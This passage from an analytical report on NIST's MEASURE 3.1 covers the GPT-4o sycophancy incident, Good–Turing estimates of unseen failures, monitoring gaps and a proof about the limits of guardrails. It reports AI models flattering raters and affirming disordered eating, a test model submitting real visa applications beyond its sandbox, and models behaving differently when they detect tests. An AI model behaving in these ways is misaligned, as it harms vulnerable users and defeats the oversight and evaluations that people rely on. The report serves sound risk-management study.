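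In one change, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Reward signals are scores that make a model more likely to repeat some answers than others. OpenAI believes this and the other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how sycophantic models can exploit quirks in the people who judge them, so that their answers seem better without improving.

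The pre-launch trial with users had a related weakness, because OpenAI judges these trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model trained to please raters was likely to do well. The expert testers who felt uneasy did little to identify the problem, because some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but neither was part of the release process. Strictly speaking, the company had anticipated the risk, but it had no measure of it and no rule for stopping a launch without one. This makes the case a better example of MEASURE 3.2 than of a risk nobody could imagine.

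Users soon found problems worse than flattery. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts an example, first reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder, asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and received them. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, so users had no particular reason to look for a change in behaviour.

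OpenAI withdrew the update within days, but about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI blamed the flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback. In a fuller account three days later, it added that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they did a year earlier. That change made the same flattery more dangerous, and clustering conversations by topic is a good way to notice changes like it.

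OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. Its *GPT-5 System Card*, from August 2025, lists reduced sycophancy among the new model's improvements. According to results quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, the sycophancy score on a fixed set of conversations fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, and early measurements on real traffic showed a drop of 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The commentary describes this as welcome in the short term but warns that training against noticeable flattery may produce a kind that people miss.

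OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standing tests in October 2025. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a process similar to the housing association's: define the harm, begin measuring it, check the definition with outside experts, reduce the harm, and measure again. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be 750,000 people if it had 500 million weekly users.

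The estimate is uncertain because software that looks for something so rare will also flag many harmless conversations. The clinicians who graded answers on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed only 71–77% of the time. On a set of hard conversations about emotional reliance, the share of acceptable answers rose from 50.7% for the August version of GPT-5 to 97.6% for the October version, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

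By August 2026 the company was testing for this with simulated users. OpenAI reported 0.961 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.989 for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, and considered the two largely comparable. These scores come from a different test than the one used in October 2025, so they don't show a decline since then. In the same report, the self-harm score fell from 0.967 to 0.901, a statistically significant drop, but trials with real users showed no increase in bad answers. OpenAI said it would investigate the discrepancy.

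Neither that report nor the one OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra in September has a separate heading for sycophancy, though the company may still test for it internally or under another name. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, is the place to start for the current position.

### Estimating what is still unseen

The Good–Turing estimate gives an organisation a partial answer to how many problems it has yet to find. Alan Turing devised it while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Ecologists use it to judge how much of a habitat's wildlife they have not yet seen.

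Suppose an organisation has 200 reports of problems and has sorted them into kinds, of which 24 have occurred exactly once. The chance that the next report will be of a new kind is about the number of kinds seen once divided by the number of reports:

24 / 200 = 12%

We can see why by removing one of the 200 reports at random and treating it as the next report after the other 199. It is of a new kind only if none of the others matches it, which is true of 24 of the 200.

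The 12% has a wide margin of error. If 10 kinds have occurred exactly twice, a standard formula for large samples gives a 95% interval of 12% ± 1.96 × √(24 × (1 − 0.12) + 2 × 10)/200, or roughly 6% to 18%. The 12% is also a share of future reports, not a count of unseen kinds. The statistician Anne Chao's lower bound for that count is the square of the number of kinds seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice. Here it is 24²/(2 × 10), or about 29 kinds, any of which could be trivial or catastrophic.

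The calculation is most useful for deciding where to look. If the figure is 3% for customer complaints and 25% for bug bounty reports, an extra hour spent reading the bounty reports is more likely to turn up something new.

All of this depends on some strong assumptions:

- **Reports arrive independently.** If a news story prompts 50 more complaints about one known fault, the estimate drops from 24/200 to 24/250, or 9.6%, although nobody has learned anything about the other faults.
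- **People sort the reports consistently.** Someone who treats every product's refund error as a separate kind will get more kinds seen once, and a higher estimate, than someone who puts them all together.
- **The next report comes from the same source as the earlier ones.** The estimate can't cover harms that nobody recognises or reports, such as the dangerous battery advice that the retailer's reviewers marked correct.
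- **The mix of problems stays the same.** A model update can remove some faults, make others more common and introduce faults that were impossible before. The old 200 reports then describe a system that no longer exists. The organisation should start a new count after each major update, and expect a very uncertain estimate until reports build up.

Software researchers have tried the method on automated testing, where a program feeds another program huge numbers of inputs to make it fail. In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme proposed treating this testing as a search for species. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme and colleagues found that the usual estimates were much too low when the testing tool learned from its earlier discoveries. Such a tool gets better at reaching new faults as it runs, so its next input doesn't resemble a random draw from the same source. People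 hunting for bounties learn from each other's finds in much the same way.

Applications of the Good–Turing estimate to AI failures seem to be rarer. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) uses it to work out how often certain language models must invent facts, based on how many facts occur only once in their training data. The paper covers only this one known kind of failure. An organisation that applies the estimate to its own incident reports can easily check it by calculating it from the first 100 reports and comparing the result with the share of the next 20 that are of a new kind.

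## Whether the task is feasible

There are four main reasons to doubt that organisations can do what MEASURE 3.1 asks. Its wording is vague, monitoring methods are immature, companies gain little by looking for risks, and a NIST scientist has published a proof about the limits of any fixed set of safeguards.

### A requirement with no pass mark

MEASURE 3.1 sets no threshold, interval or test of success, so an organisation could file minutes from a monthly risk meeting and never find a new risk. An assessor who read the subcategory literally would have little reason to object, because the organisation would have the approaches, personnel and documentation it calls for.

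NIST's best defence is that one text has to fit many uses. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital that uses a vision model to diagnose skin cancer and a retailer that uses the same model to process returned stock. The hospital has to worry that the model is less accurate on darker skin, while the retailer has to worry that fraudsters will learn to fool it. No single error rate or review interval would suit both.

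That explains only part of the vagueness. *New Report*, NIST's March 2026 announcement of a study on monitoring, still listed how often to monitor and whether to base monitoring on the level of risk among the open questions. Three years after publishing the framework, NIST probably couldn't have given a well-founded monitoring interval even for one kind of system.

It could still have set a minimum. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), a set of comments from five researchers, proposed one for a related task. Organisations would revisit their lists of a system's possible uses and misuses at key milestones or at regular intervals, such as yearly, whichever came first. This kind of rule would suit both the hospital and the retailer, because either could choose a shorter interval. The researchers didn't call MEASURE 3.1 vague, and they expected the Playbook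 to be practical for organisations of many sizes.

The researchers also doubted the draft's claim that "Organizations will want to identify and track emergent risks". They suggested saying instead that tracking such risks would enhance an organisation's risk management, and NIST used that wording in version 1.0. The new wording is more accurate, since some organisations would rather not look for these risks, but it also turns an expectation into advice.

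UC Berkeley also objected to the draft limiting measurement and response to the "most significant risks". It argued that lesser risks may be cheap to fix. In the final text, MEASURE 1.1 covers all the risks listed under Map, starting with the most significant. The change matters for unanticipated risks because they often look minor at first, as the housing association's problem did when it started with three dripping taps.

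Requiring teams to find a set number of new risks would be worse than setting no target. If NIST required five a year, staff could split one fault into five entries, and a team with a simple, stable system would have to invent some. An assessor can learn more from how many planted faults a team catches, like the known bad conversations in the retailer's review queue. If a team found nothing new in a year but caught nine of ten planted faults, the assessor would have some reason to believe its result. The assessor still couldn't tell from this test how well the team would spot a risk nobody had thought of.

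### Methods that practitioners lack

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report numbered AI 800-4, provides the most detailed evidence on methods. It draws on three workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts, as well as specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments by theme. The team also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and finding the rest through citations and participants' suggestions.

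Participants complained that there were no standards to judge their monitoring against, and that it was often unclear what to monitor. Some asked whether anyone had established baselines. They also wanted thresholds for how far a system may deviate from its baseline before someone has to act.

Another common problem was a lack of ground truth, meaning a trustworthy record of the right answers. Such records can arrive late, be expensive or be impossible to get. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower will default, and it never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

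Drift is harder to detect when a team keeps repairing the system. One participant asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention would affect the monitoring of drift. If engineers patch a support assistant every week, its error rate may stay flat while customers' questions change a great deal. The flat rate then reflects the engineers' work as much as the assistant's stability, and it could jump if they stopped patching.

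Participants expected most users to ignore pop-up surveys, leaving only the unhappy ones to respond. Some also didn't know what their organisation planned to do with the anomalies it found.

The longest list of problems concerned how people and AI systems affect each other. This subject took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the research, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected it. One participant asked how to document changes in people's behaviour as they use a system. Such changes include doctors no longer checking AI summaries and tenants learning which words get a plumber sent. Methods may therefore be weakest for some of the emergent risks that MEASURE 3.1 covers.

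AI 800-4 is a collection of views. It doesn't measure how often monitoring fails or test MEASURE 3.1. The organisers asked participants to describe gaps, barriers and open questions, so they were bound to produce a long list of problems.

Many of these gaps make it hard to compare organisations, but they don't stop an organisation from monitoring its own system. The retailer needed no national standard to choose its baselines, get ground truth from its reviewers and decide in advance when to act. Even the bank could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay, though this would be expensive.

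A single organisation still cannot detect some harms. Rao and colleagues cite harm that is spread over thousands of people and may be impossible to observe in any one of them. Suppose a hiring tool lowers older applicants' chance of an interview from 20% to 19%. No applicant could notice, so none would complain. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an employer would need about 25,000 applicants in each age group. Few employers have that many, but the tool's supplier might if its customers shared their results.

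### Incentives, cost and visibility

An organisation that looks for new risks spends money and time immediately and may benefit much later or not at all. One workshop participant told NIST that suppliers have no incentive to build monitoring unless customers will pay for it as an extra feature. Another described waiting months for permission to run field studies that were exempt from the usual rules on research with people. Qualified staff are hard to hire, and human review quickly gets expensive. The retailer, for example, calculated that a tighter bound would take ten full-time reviewers.

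Recording a risk in the register can also create a legal problem, because the company can no longer claim that it didn't know, and an injured customer's lawyer may ask for the entry. This gives companies a reason to write less down, which is the opposite of what MEASURE 3.1 asks. Security weaknesses are easier to discuss because companies work together to make their products more secure. McGregor, who runs the AI Incident Database, described AI security as technically and bureaucratically hard but "commercially simpler".

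Even a willing organisation may lack the information it needs. If the retailer buys its assistant from a supplier, it may not know when the supplier changes the underlying model, and the supplier never sees the complaints the retailer receives. A contract can partly solve this by requiring the supplier to give notice of model changes, include a version number with each answer, and promptly warn the retailer of faults that other customers report. Participants in NIST's workshops also worried about employees using AI through personal accounts, which their employers can't monitor.

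NIST has begun work on sharing incident information. It held a workshop on incident management on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants, and published the findings on 2 November as Internal Report (IR) 8621. NIST says future work includes information sharing and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users. It also plans to update its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents.

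This work may not reach everyday failures. In the workshop's opening slides, *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two workstreams, one on attacks against AI systems and one on misuse and malfunction. The second would focus on harm to national security and public safety, so wrong answers about refunds are unlikely to be a priority. Its working definition also requires the AI to have caused harm, which excludes near-misses. In the keynote, *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, Thompson listed the status of near-misses among the questions NIST might help settle and warned that most incidents of harm go unreported.

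A common format would help organisations learn from reported incidents, since each public database now uses its own criteria. NIST's *ISO/IEC 25870*, another set of workshop slides, covers an international standard for what data an AI incident report should contain. The standard's drafters have compared existing systems for reporting software vulnerabilities, unsafe consumer products and problems with medicines.

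Governments can also change the incentives. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts an incident that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. A White House task force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put a defence official in charge of designing a disclosure process.

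This pressure falls on the companies that build advanced models, and does little to make a retailer or a housing association look harder for AI risks. A duty to disclose incidents can even discourage a company from looking for them, unless regulators also penalise companies that don't look.

### What companies disclose

There is little direct evidence of how well companies monitor their AI systems, so researchers study what companies publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores the developers of large general-purpose models out of 100 for transparency. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Companies disclosed the least about their training data and computing power, and about the use and effects of their main models.

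The fall doesn't necessarily mean that each company became more secretive, because the 2025 edition added indicators, including some on usage data and monitoring, and assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were considerably more transparent than the rest, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. This may be because business customers ask for information before they sign a contract, which is encouraging for a deployer that wants to learn more about the model it is buying.

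Saeri and colleagues looked beyond developers to the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. They gathered 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, and checked whether each company acknowledged any of 24 AI risks. They found that 32% of the largest 100 acknowledged none, and they estimated that share at 62% for the largest 1,000, with a 95% interval of 54% to 70%.

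The figures are lower still for risks that tend to appear once a system is in use. Of the largest 100 companies, 96 deploy AI, but only 18 acknowledged that AI systems may perform unreliably, and only 6 mentioned overreliance or unsafe use. Seventy-one reported acting against AI risks, but rarely in enough detail for the researchers to tell which risk the action addressed.

Companies were no more likely to acknowledge the risks that experts considered most severe than other risks. The correlation was −0.16, but with only 24 risks its 95% interval ran from −0.54 to 0.28, so the study could have been too small to detect a moderate relationship.

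The study shows that an outsider usually can't tell whether a large company is doing the work that MEASURE 3.1 describes. A company may manage a risk carefully without mentioning it, or mention it in an annual report and do nothing, so the study doesn't show that the companies fail to track risks. The researchers emailed 173 of the companies to ask for corrections and missing documents, and 16 replied. Their sample also left out several leading AI developers because they had no publicly traded shares.

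Saeri and colleagues want companies to report on a standard set of AI risks, on other risks relevant to their sector and role, and on what they are doing about each one. They cite a study in which British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government required them to report emissions. The comparison only partly holds, because a company can measure its emissions but can't list risks it hasn't found. A standard list could also discourage companies from looking for risks that aren't on it. One remedy would be to ask each company, as an assessor would, how it found its newest risks.

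### What Vassilev's proof rules out

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2026) applies a result in logic to guardrails, which are the rules, filters and monitors that keep an AI system from answering forbidden requests. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no finite set of mathematical rules is enough to prove every mathematical truth. Vassilev, who works at NIST, uses a later version of the argument, which concerns the length of computer programs.

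There are infinitely many forbidden requests, because anyone can make a longer version of an existing one. For any large number n, the claim that no program of n bits or fewer can output a particular request is true of infinitely many forbidden requests, because only finitely many programs are that short and each outputs at most one request.

Suppose an automatic checker could verify the claim for one of them. Someone could then write a program that tries every forbidden request with every possible proof until the checker accepts a proof, and then outputs the matching request. The program has to contain the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, and a fixed amount of other code. If n is a million, writing it takes 20 bits, so the program will be shorter than n bits as long as the rest of the code fits into the remaining 999,980. But it would then output a request that no program shorter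 than n bits can output, which is a contradiction. The checker can therefore never verify the claim, even though it is true.

Vassilev concludes that some forbidden requests will get past any finite set of guardrails, and gives a second version of the theorem for real models, which accept only requests of limited length. This conclusion goes further than the steps above. The checker can't verify a truth about how short a program could produce the request, but a guardrail can block the request without knowing that truth. For example, a guardrail that refused every request would let nothing forbidden through. The practical claim must therefore be about guardrails that still allow useful requests. Its best support may be two simpler points that Vassilev also makes: language is ambiguous, and nobody has the resources to test every possible input.

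NIST presented the proof in June 2026 as support for replacing "one and done" security with continuous monitoring and updating. If no fixed set of guardrails is enough, a team has to keep searching for weaknesses, update the guardrails when it finds one, and prepare to limit the damage from those it misses. Updating helps because a request that got past the old rules may not get past the new ones. Vassilev's aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have.

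The proof doesn't show that tracking fails, because organisations can meet MEASURE 3.1 by identifying risks regularly, without finding them all. Many of those risks, such as the tool misreading two-column CVs, involve no attacker. An organisation can also learn of a failure from its consequences, such as a complaint or a plumber's wasted visit, even when every filter has missed the cause.

The proof's limit on guardrails also applies to risk tracking, because Vassilev counts automatic detection of drift and anomalies among the guardrails. A monitor that nobody revises will keep the same blind spots, and the organisation needs people to read the reports that its software can't classify. Rao and colleagues also note that some models seem to behave differently when they detect a test, which makes evidence from ordinary use more valuable.
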